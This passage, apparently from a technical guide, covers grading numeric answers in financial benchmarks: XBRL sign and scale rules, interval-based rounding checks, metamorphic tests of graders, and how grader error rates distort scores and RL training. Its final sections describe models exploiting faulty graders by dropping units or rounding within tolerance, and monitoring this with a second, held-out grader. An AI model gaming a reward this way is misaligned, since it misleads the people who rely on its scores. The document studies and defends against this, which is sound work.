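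In Inline XBRL, the tag covers only the digits. XBRL International's guide to the specification, *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026), explains that parentheses, dashes and colours that mark a negative number must stay outside the tag. Only the `sign` attribute can make the value negative, so the software does not have to interpret the parentheses.

The person or program that writes the tag decides the sign based on what the item means. In one example from XBRL International, a report shows interest expense as (437) because it reduces a total. The tagged value is positive, since an expense of minus $437 million would make no sense. A net loss does need the minus sign, because the same item, "Net profit (loss)", covers both profits and losses. The sign in a reference record should also depend on what the item means, so a cost printed in parentheses should be recorded as a positive number.

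Recalculating a total can expose a wrong sign. In another of the organisation's examples, sales of 12,725 minus cost of sales of 10,522 give a gross margin of 2,203. If someone records the cost as negative, the same subtraction gives 23,247. A dataset builder can run this check on any record whose figure is part of a printed total, but the check misses an error if the formula has a matching mistake.

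Inline XBRL scales percentages the same way it scales other numbers. In a table of examples from XBRL International, "12%" has a scale of -2 and is stored as 0.12, and "$12.34 million" has a scale of 6 and is stored as 12,340,000. The same guidance requires an explicit number format because "12,001" can mean twelve thousand and one or, in countries that use a decimal comma, twelve and one thousandth. A grader for European reports also needs a field for the number format.

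### Scale and accuracy are separate

The `decimals` attribute records the value's accuracy in decimal places, with negative numbers for places to the left of the decimal point. It doesn't change the value. "$12.34 million" has a scale of 6 because it is in millions and a `decimals` value of -4 because it is accurate to the nearest $10,000.

A figure can also be exact, which XBRL marks as `INF`, for infinitely many decimals. XBRL International's *Precision, Decimals and Units 1.0* (2008) contrasts a tax rate set by law, which is exact, with the share of loans in default, which someone has calculated and rounded. XBRL International is not endorsing this guidance while it reviews later corrections to the standard. The distinction is still useful for a grader, because an answer of 20.9% is wrong if the law sets a rate of 21%.

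Filers do confuse the two attributes. XBRL US (2011) describes a number marked as accurate to the million that includes 867,000, and a value of 23 marked as accurate to four decimals. Typed fields can therefore contain errors, as bare numbers can. A simple check for figures copied from a table is to test whether the value is a whole multiple of its stated accuracy. Revenue of 5,236,000, stated to the nearest thousand, passes. The check doesn't suit the requested precision in the records above, because that field specifies how the model should round and the stored value is deliberately unrounded.

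### Rounded figures as intervals

Rounded figures often don't add up exactly. In an example from XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*, a company reports debtors of €12.1 million, cash of €45.4 million and current assets of €57.6 million. The first two add up to €57.5 million, even though all three figures are correctly rounded. XBRL's older check ignored the accuracy of the figures and raised false warnings in such cases. XBRL International finalised a replacement in February 2023.

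The new check treats each rounded figure as a range of possible values. For a value `v` with `d` decimals, XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022), the candidate version of the standard, defines the range as:

`[v - 0.5 * 10**(-d), v + 0.5 * 10**(-d)]`

A value of 5,000 accurate to the nearest thousand can represent anything from 4,500 to 5,500. To add two figures, the check adds their lower limits and their upper limits. Debtors lie between 12.05 and 12.15 and cash between 45.35 and 45.45, so their sum lies between 57.40 and 57.60. The reported total represents a value between 57.55 and 57.65. The two ranges overlap, so the check finds no inconsistency.

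If a report gives the same figure twice at different accuracies, the check uses the overlap between their ranges. For example, 5,000 to the nearest thousand and 5,500 to the nearest hundred overlap from 5,450 to 5,500. The standard also has a mode for companies that cut off digits instead of rounding, in which 5,000 means anything from 5,000 up to, but not including, 6,000.

The overlap test is too lenient for grading a copied figure. In thousands, 5,236 stands for 5,235.5 to 5,236.5, and a wrong answer of 5,237 stands for 5,236.5 to 5,237.5. The standard counts these ranges as overlapping because they touch at 5,236.5. This makes sense when checking a company's totals, because the company may round a half either up or down. Grading needs a stricter test, such as whether the stored value lies within the answer's range. The stored 5,236 lies outside the range for 5,237, so the answer fails.

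Intervals also limit how many decimals a question can sensibly ask for. If both of the invented company's revenue figures are rounded to the nearest thousand, growth could be anywhere from about 8.79% to 8.83%. One decimal place is safe, but a second mostly tests whether the model divides the printed figures correctly, and four would test only that. An XBRL US data-quality rule checks reported ratios against such ranges and allows an extra cent for per-share amounts.

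### The grader rebuilt for MultiHiertt

Cho and Sun were studying when a company can release a model's answers without human review, so they needed the answers to be graded correctly. They found that MultiHiertt's official evaluator sometimes mishandled signs, units and precision.

One question asks for a sum of pension-related figures from the metals company Arconic. The calculation is 13 + 16 + 18 - 24 - 37 - 25 = -39, and the reference answer is also -39. The evaluator's parser removed the minus sign from the model's answer, compared 39 with -39 and rejected the answer.

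The rebuilt grader keeps signs and allows unit conversions that the financial context supports. If the question asks for a particular precision, that takes priority. Otherwise the required precision depends on the kind of quantity:

| Kind of quantity | Required precision | Example from the invented company or another |
|---|---|---|
| Count | exact | 22 companies, not 21 |
| Money | nearest whole requested unit | 5,236 for revenue in thousands |
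| Amount per share | two decimals | $1.28 |
| Percentage | one decimal | 8.8% for revenue growth |
| Other calculated quantity | two significant digits | 1.1 for a ratio of 1.088 |

The grader also accepts more digits than required if they are correct, so 8.81% passes for growth.

These defaults are sensible, but the accuracy of the one for money depends heavily on the unit in the question. If a question asks for the invented company's revenue in millions, rounding to the nearest whole unit gives $5 million, which is 4.5% too low. If it asks for billions, rounding gives zero. A question that asks for a large unit should therefore also specify the number of decimal places.

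Even with better rules, the rebuilt grader rejected most of the correct answers. It accepted 25,117 of 84,950 answers. Cho and Sun then had a language model check the verdicts against the original reports, and a researcher settled ambiguous cases. This review reversed 45,275 rejections and 190 acceptances, which raised the number of answers marked correct to 70,202. About three quarters of the grader's rejections were false penalties, and less than 1% of its acceptances were false rewards.

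These shares don't measure unit errors alone, because Cho and Sun don't break the reversals down by cause. Each question also contributed ten answers from successive rounds of revision, so one misjudged answer could count many times. Some reversals corrected errors in the benchmark's reference answers. In a question about Citigroup's pension plans, the reference answer of -252 left out two components, and the right answer was -198. Recording the unit and sign correctly would not have prevented this error.

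### A procedure for comparing an answer with its record

The following procedure uses the records above. Like XBRL, it converts every figure to a basic unit, and like Cho and Sun's grader, it accepts extra digits if they are correct:

1. Take the marked final answer. If it contains more than one number, send it for review.
2. Parse the number in the dataset's number format. Make it negative if it has a minus sign or if parentheses enclose it.
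3. Identify the unit. If the answer has none, use the requested scale. If the unit is of the wrong kind, such as a percent sign on revenue, or the currency is wrong, fail the answer.
4. Convert the number to the basic unit, for example by multiplying by 1,000 for thousands or by 0.01 for percent.
5. Work out the *rounding step*, which is the size of one unit in the last digit written. For "$5.236 million" it is $1,000. Fail the answer if it differs from the stored value by more than half a step, plus a tiny allowance for computer arithmetic.
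6. Fail the answer if its rounding step is larger than the requested precision allows. Otherwise, pass it.

Here is the result for six answers:

| Question | Answer | Converted value | Rounding step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 revenue | $5.236 million | 5,236,000 | 1,000 | pass | same amount in another scale |
| 2024 revenue | 5,236 million | 5,236,000,000 | 1,000,000 | fail | 1,000 times too large |
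| Revenue growth | 8.81% | 0.0881 | 0.0001 | pass | extra digit is correct |
| Revenue growth | 9% | 0.09 | 0.01 | fail | correctly rounded, but too coarse |
| Change in net result | (134) | -134,000 | 1,000 | pass | parentheses mean minus, and the question supplies the unit |
| Change in net result | 134 | 134,000 | 1,000 | fail | wrong sign |

The answer of 9% passes step 5 but fails at step 6, which prevents answers from getting a wider tolerance by using fewer digits. If the program also stores the step at which each answer failed, the builder can use it to do a first sorting of the errors.

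The procedure still penalises some correct calculations. If a model gives growth as a bare 0.0881, step 3 interprets it as 0.0881%, because the question asked for a percentage. The grader also reads "$5,236,000" as thousands and rejects it. An exception for money carries little risk, since a model that writes 5,236,000 almost certainly means dollars. An exception for ratios would make the fund fee ambiguous again, because a bare 0.85 could mean 0.85% or 85%. Fixing the unit in the question gives 0.85 only one meaning, and keeping it unambiguous is more important than accepting a few badly formatted answers.

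### The cost of dictating the format

A question that asks for revenue "in thousands of dollars" reveals the scale given in the table's header, so a model can copy 5,236 and get full credit without looking for the scale. Similarly, if the question says to calculate 2024 minus 2023, the model doesn't have to decide which year to subtract from the other. *FinanceReasoning* accepts this drawback in its rewritten questions so that answers can be graded strictly.

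Much of the cost is avoidable. A question can fix the unit without giving away the table's scale:

| Wording for 2024 revenue | Does the model need the table's scale? | Result for a bare 5,236 |
|---|---|---|
| "in thousands of dollars" | no | pass |
| "in millions of dollars, to three decimals" | yes | fail |
| "with its unit" | yes | fail |

The second wording is the easiest to grade because the only expected number is 5.236. A model that overlooks the header and reads 5,236 as whole dollars will answer 0.005. However, the question also tests conversion, so a wrong answer could come from misreading the table or from misplacing the decimal point.

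The third wording is closer to how people ask about company accounts, and it makes the model choose a unit. For this wording, step 3 has to reject an answer without a unit instead of filling the unit in, which also removes the advantage of leaving out the word "thousand".

Scoring the number and the unit separately gives back some of the information that a single verdict hides. The number score checks whether the digits match, ignoring powers of ten, and the unit score checks whether the number and its unit together give the right amount:

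| Answer to the third wording | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $5.236 million | right | right |
| 5,236 thousand dollars | right | right |
| 5,236 million dollars | right | wrong |
| 5,236 | right | missing |
| 4,812 thousand dollars | wrong | not scored |

The last answer gets no unit score because the model used the wrong year, so its amount would be wrong in any unit. The FinReason Cup's graders likewise check the second value only if the first is right. The unit score should depend on the amount rather than on a matching label, which is what TAT-QA's scale score checks.

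Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 amounts completely right, but one has the right digits in 95 answers and the other in 62. The first model mainly needs to learn units, while the second needs to learn to find the right figures. The number score is less reliable for short answers, because an answer of 50 has the same digits as a reference of 5 even when the mistake isn't one of scale.

In training, only an answer with both the number and the unit right should earn the reward, because partial credit can make wrong units more common on hard questions. The unit score is also not very informative for questions that specify the table's own unit, so a dataset needs some questions of the second or third kind. Training only on the first kind gives a model no practice in working out the scale.

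## Testing a grader before training on it

A grader can have sensible rules and still fail because one clean-up step deletes a unit before the comparison. Its builder can find many such faults in minutes, without running a model, by running the grader on answers already known to be right or wrong.

The simplest check is to grade every reference answer against itself. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports that all 2,250 of its reference solutions pass its grading rule. A grader that can't parse parentheses would fail this check on a finance dataset that stores losses as text like "(1,284)".

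### Altering right answers

The next step is to change right answers in known ways and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Xin (2026) used it in *Where the Verifier Fails*, the audit of four mathematics graders mentioned earlier. The method needs no human judges, because the alteration determines whether the answer is still right. This allowed Xin to collect 307,420 verdicts from 4,990 reference answers.

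The table below applies the idea to a question that asks for the invented company's 2024 revenue to the nearest thousand, with its unit. The sample grader stores 5,236 as the reference and deletes commas, currency signs and scale words from the answer. It then accepts any number within 1% of the reference, of 100 times the reference, or of a hundredth of the reference. The unaltered answer, "5,236 thousand", passes.

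| Alteration | Altered answer | Should the verdict change? | Does it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other notation | $5.236 million | no | yes | false penalty |
| Number times 100 | 523,600 thousand | yes | no | false reward |
| Number times 1,000 | 5,236,000 thousand | yes | yes | correct |
| Scale word times 1,000 | 5,236 million | yes | no | false reward |
| Sign flipped | -5,236 thousand | yes | yes | correct |
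| Adjacent year | 4,812 thousand | yes | yes | correct |
| Harder rounding | 5,200 thousand | yes | no | false reward |

The third and fourth rows state the same wrong amount, but the grader marks only one of them wrong. A test that multiplied the number without changing the scale word would have missed this fault.

One reference answer isn't enough, because many faults appear only for certain values. The adjacent-year test works here because revenue changed by 8.8%, but it would fail for a company whose revenue changed by 0.5%. Testing only positive numbers won't reveal that the parser drops parentheses. The grader in Xin's audit starts accepting answers that are off by one at 10,000, because its tolerance is 0.01% and 0.01% of 10,000 is 1. With a tolerance of 1%, it would start at 100. The test set should therefore include losses, zeros, ratios near 1 and amounts of very different sizes.

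The program that makes the alterations also has to check that each one has its intended effect. For example, swapping the year leaves the answer right if the company had the same revenue in both years, and rounding 5,000 to the nearest hundred doesn't change it.

Even trivial changes to an answer can make a grader fail. For the default settings of Math-Verify, a widely used grading library, Xin traced 93.0% of the failures on equivalent answers to spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after a fraction. A finance test should include "5,236 thousand." with the full stop.

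Hedged answers are also useful test cases. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested its grader on made-up answers that named two alternatives or negated the right one. In finance, a grader that takes the first number would accept "8.81% or 0.0881%", which should fail. The rule in *Scientific Agents* read only the first number, so it rejected one correct numeric answer under every variant tested.

The builder should also test both ends of the accepted range. *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a financial research benchmark, checked that every value within a stated tolerance still rounded to the right final answer. For growth of 8.81%, a 1% tolerance accepts values from 8.72% to 8.90%. These round to 8.7% and 8.9% at one decimal place, so the tolerance is too wide for a question that asks for 8.8%. With a 0.2% tolerance, both ends round to 8.8%.

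#### Crashes and unsupported forms

The test should record whether the grader accepted each answer, rejected it or gave no verdict. Training code often turns a crash into a reward of 0, so a grader that crashes on every loss written in parentheses appears to reject all the wrong ones correctly. One grader in Xin's audit gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and was right about all the rest. It needed a better parser, and changing its comparison rule would not have helped.

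Before running the tests, the builder has to list the forms the grader should accept. When Xin added a percent sign to 20 answers, one configuration of Math-Verify accepted all 20 and another rejected all 20. Xin doesn't count these rejections as errors, because the graders' makers hadn't promised to handle percent signs. A finance grader has to handle them, so rejecting these answers would be a serious fault.

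### Having people check real answers

Alteration tests show which errors a grader can make. How often it makes them depends on what the model writes, so people also need to read a sample of real answers. The sample needs to include rejected answers to find false penalties and accepted answers to find false rewards. Reading only accepted answers would have missed most of the errors that Cho and Sun found in grading MultiHiertt.

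The reviewers shouldn't know the grader's verdicts. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two people judged 200 outputs without seeing them. Two of the false acceptances they found were numbers one unit away from the reference but inside the relative tolerance. Xin found the same weakness by alteration.

The sample needs enough wrong answers as well as right ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports on 141 answers to open questions, 115 of them right. Exact matching rejected 48 of the right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which checks whether one text contains the other, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. With only 26 wrong answers, a grader that accepts none of them could still have a false-reward rate of about 11%.

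The builder should hold out some of the checked answers while adjusting the rule. In *EngTrace*, the rule for symbolic answers found 99% of the equivalent answers in the set used to develop it, but only 84% in 30 new readings. The second set is small, but one would expect a drop like this from a rule fitted to its own test cases.

### How error rates change a score

Two rates describe the grader's errors: the share of wrong answers that it accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula that connects them to a model's score. They wrote it for model judges, but it holds for any pass-or-fail grader:

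`score = accuracy * (1 - false_penalty_rate) + (1 - accuracy) * false_reward_rate`

Assume that a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Here is what it does to two models that each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 200 | 800 |
| Right and accepted (95%) | 190 | 760 |
| Wrong answers | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong and accepted (20%) | 160 | 40 |
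| Reported score | 35% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 20% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 46% | 5% |

The weak model's score is 15 points too high because it has 800 wrong answers that the grader could wrongly accept, compared with 200 for the strong model. The strong model's score is correct only because 40 false rewards cancel 40 false penalties, and 80 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The measured gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 45.

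In training, the last row matters more than the score. Nearly half the answers for which the weak model earns a reward are wrong.

This pattern depends on false rewards being the more common error. A grader that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 20% of right ones would lower the weak model's score from 20% to 16% and the strong model's from 80% to 64%. A strict format rule therefore lowers the better model's score by more points.

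If the rates are known, the builder can reverse the formula:

`accuracy = (score - false_reward_rate) / (1 - false_reward_rate - false_penalty_rate)`

For the weak model, this gives (0.35 - 0.20) / 0.75, or 20%. The result is uncertain because the rates come from a sample. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers checked by hand, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, even if the test itself is very large. Checking 175 wrong answers and 25 right ones instead reduces the margin to about 7 points, because most of the uncertainty in the weak model's result comes from the false-reward rate.

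Reviewers usually sample by verdict, since they don't know in advance which answers are right. To estimate the false-reward rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, they need to weight each group by its share of all answers. Suppose the grader accepts 35% of the weak model's answers, and reviewers read 200 accepted answers and 200 rejected ones, finding 91 wrong in the first group and 3 right in the second. The estimated accuracy is 0.35 × 109/200 + 0.65 × 3/200, or about 20%, so about 80% of answers are wrong. Wrong accepted answers are 0.35 × 91/200, or about 16% of all answers, and dividing by 80% gives a false-reward rate of about 20%. Reporting 91/200, or 46%, would be a mistake, because that is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

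#### What the rates imply for training

The 0.75 in the correction, which is 1 minus the grader's two error rates, also indicates which way training will go. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a grader that errs at random. They found that right answers become more common when this number is positive, the model learns nothing when it is zero, and wrong answers take over when it is negative. They saw the same turning point when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python code and added errors to its rewards.

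The kind of error still matters. Gupta and Joshi quote that study's final scores for a model trained with each of two graders whose value was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false penalties and 14.6 when most were false rewards, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

A high overall value can also hide one type of question where the value is negative. This happens when the parser turns a stored "(1,284)" into 1,284 and the model writes losses with a minus sign, its only mistake being to leave the sign out. The grader then rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, so the value is 1 - 1 - 1, or -1. If such questions supply a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, and the grader is perfect elsewhere, the overall value is still 0.8. The builder should therefore calculate the rates separately for amounts, ratios, negative values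 and changes.

A grader's error rates also depend on the model it grades, so a builder shouldn't assume that rates measured on one model apply to another. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A stored reference should limit this effect, but a strong model's wrong answers may well be close enough to the reference to fall within the tolerance.

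### FinanceReasoning's revised questions and rules

*FinanceReasoning* is the fullest published case of a team repairing financial questions, references and grading rules together. The work covered 1,330 questions in four public test sets. The reviewers were eight graduate students with backgrounds in finance and computer science and two experts with the CFA, a professional investment qualification. They revised 208 questions (15.6%):

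| Test set | Questions | Answer corrected | Question clarified | Total revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 (6.9%) | 58 (7.3%) | 113 (14.2%) |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 (6.6%) | 9 (3.1%) | 28 (9.7%) |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 (12.8%) | 1 (2.1%) | 7 (14.9%) |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 45 (22.5%) | 60 (30.0%) |

Some of the faults made it impossible to earn the point by answering correctly. One CodeFinQA question asked about debt due in 2006, but its table began in 2007. The reviewers changed the year to 2011 and asked for a percentage, which made the answer 9.562. In FinCode, the stored answer for a bond's yield was 3.77% when the correct yield was 8.71%, so a model that calculated correctly lost the point.

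The team also replaced BizBench's 1% margin and FinanceMath's comparison with the stricter criteria described earlier, which state units and signs and allow an error of only 0.2%. Two DeepSeek models took the tests before and after:

| Test set | V3 before | V3 after | R1 before | R1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 61.76 | 85.41 | 60.88 | 87.42 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 89.24 | 91.67 | 89.58 | 93.75 |
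| FinCode | 80.85 | 87.72 | 82.98 | 95.74 |
| FinanceMath | 58.50 | 59.50 | 71.00 | 83.50 |

(One figure must be a slip, since no whole number of right answers out of 47 gives 87.72%. The nearest possible score is 87.23%.)

Every score rose under the stricter standard. Neither the revised questions nor the narrower margin can fully explain R1's gain on CodeFinQA. The revisions account for at most 113 of its 211 additional correct answers.

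The most likely explanation for the rest is that the new criteria specified which form the model should use. One printed example has a question about "the change" in a cost, a reference answer of 17.45 and a model output of 0.17. The model had probably calculated the right ratio and written it as a decimal. With "as a percentage" added to the question, the same calculation earns the point. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed for this reason, and a new run of the model could also have produced different answers by chance.

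The changes also reversed the order of the two models on CodeFinQA. V3 led by 7 answers on the old version, and R1 led by 16 on the new one. Both gaps are small for 795 questions, so neither ranking is reliable. On FinanceMath, R1 gained 12.5 points and V3 gained only 1, and the published scores don't show why.

#### An experiment that would separate the causes

The easiest step would be to report scores separately for the 682 CodeFinQA questions that the reviewers didn't revise, the 55 with corrected answers and the 58 with clarified wording. A large gain on the 682 would suggest that the criteria or the format instructions caused it.

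A full experiment needs only two sets of model answers, one for the old wording and one for the new. The researchers would save both sets and grade each with every combination of old or new references and old or new rules, which gives eight scores without running the model again. Questions that now ask about something else, like the one moved from 2006 to 2011, need separate treatment because the new reference doesn't answer the old question. Repeating the two runs several times would show how much of the difference is chance.

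The new rule combines several changes, so the researchers should also switch on the margin, the sign check and the unit check one at a time. *EngTrace* tests its own numeric rule this way. The researchers should test format instructions in a separate condition, because adding "as a percentage" changes both what the model writes and how the grader treats it.

Saved answers can also be regraded to check the choice of tolerance. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) did this to check that its 5% tolerance lay on a plateau, where small changes to the tolerance barely affect the score because few answers lie near the limit. That can change during training if the model begins to produce answers that just pass.

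#### The 80 failures

*FinanceReasoning* also sorts 80 of R1's failures on its full benchmark of 2,238 questions:

| Error | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Used the wrong formula | 1 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| Took the wrong figure from the context | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Calculated inaccurately | 9 | 8 | 15 | 32 |

Calculation is the largest group, at 40%. The paper connects it with unit conversions, percentage formats, significant digits and signs but doesn't count these separately, so the table doesn't show how many failures involved the choices covered here. Half the cases come from the hard questions, which make up only 11% of the benchmark, so the 40% is not an estimate of calculation's share of all R1's failures.

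It is also unclear how R1 produced these answers. The paper describes them as failures from runs in which the model wrote a program, but R1 scored 85.3% on the 238 hard questions in those runs, which leaves only 35 failures for a sample of 40. When R1 reasoned in words, it failed exactly 40, and the printed examples are in words. If the sample comes from the runs in words, many of the calculation errors could disappear once a computer does the arithmetic. Having another model turn R1's reasoning into a program raised its score on the hard questions from 83.2% to 87.8%.

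An analysis of failures also depends on the grader's verdicts. It leaves out false rewards and may count false penalties as the model's mistakes. In one example, an employee "bought 200 shares at a purchase price of $40" under a plan with a 15% discount and sold them at $55. The reference answer takes another 15% off the $40 and gives a gain of $4,200. R1 reasonably read $40 as the price paid and answered $3,000. With a 1% margin, the grader would have accepted R1's answers in two of the four printed examples, the bond described earlier and an option priced at 5.44 instead of 5.46.

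### Monitoring with a second grader

A grader that passes every test on the starting model can still fail after training changes the model's answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. For financial questions, the trusted reward can come from a stricter grader that requires a unit, checks the sign and applies the requested precision.

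A second, stricter grader should score a fixed set of questions that the model doesn't train on. The average reward in training is a poor guide to progress, because filters that remove groups with identical rewards keep changing the mix of questions. The stricter grader's score also has to stay out of the reward, or the model will start adapting to that grader too.

The two graders need to make different errors. Graders that agree on correct answers can still disagree on wrong ones. In Xin's audit, two graders disagreed on only 0.4% of the equivalent answers that both could judge, but one accepted every off-by-one answer of 10,000 or more and the other rejected them all.

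Alongside the two scores, the builder should count how the model writes its answers: with or without a scale word, as a percentage or a decimal, with a minus sign or parentheses, and with how many digits. The counts help to explain a gap between the scores:

| Training score | Stricter score | Form of the answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | stable | more right answers |
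| rises | flat | more bare numbers | the model leaves out units |
| rises | flat | fewer digits | the model rounds within the tolerance |
| rises | falls | a new notation | the stricter grader may not recognise it |

Suppose the training grader's score rises from 60% to 80% while the stricter grader's score rises from 55% to 57%. People should then read a sample of the answers that only the training grader accepts, since these answers account for the growing gap. They should also read a few that both graders accept, in case both make the same mistake.

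The checks have to continue throughout the run. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which the reward and the trusted measure diverged from about step 250, and another in which they diverged near step 450. A trial of 100 steps would have missed both. If the builder saves copies of the model regularly, they can return to one from before the divergence, correct the grader and resume.

Correcting the reward only occasionally may not be enough. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct grader on every tenth step made a lasting plateau temporary. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the pattern that the faulty grader rewarded.

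A last group of test questions can show whether the model has learned to always answer in one form, whichever form the question requests. The builder asks for the same growth rate once as a percentage and once as a decimal, and counts how often the model gives the requested form.
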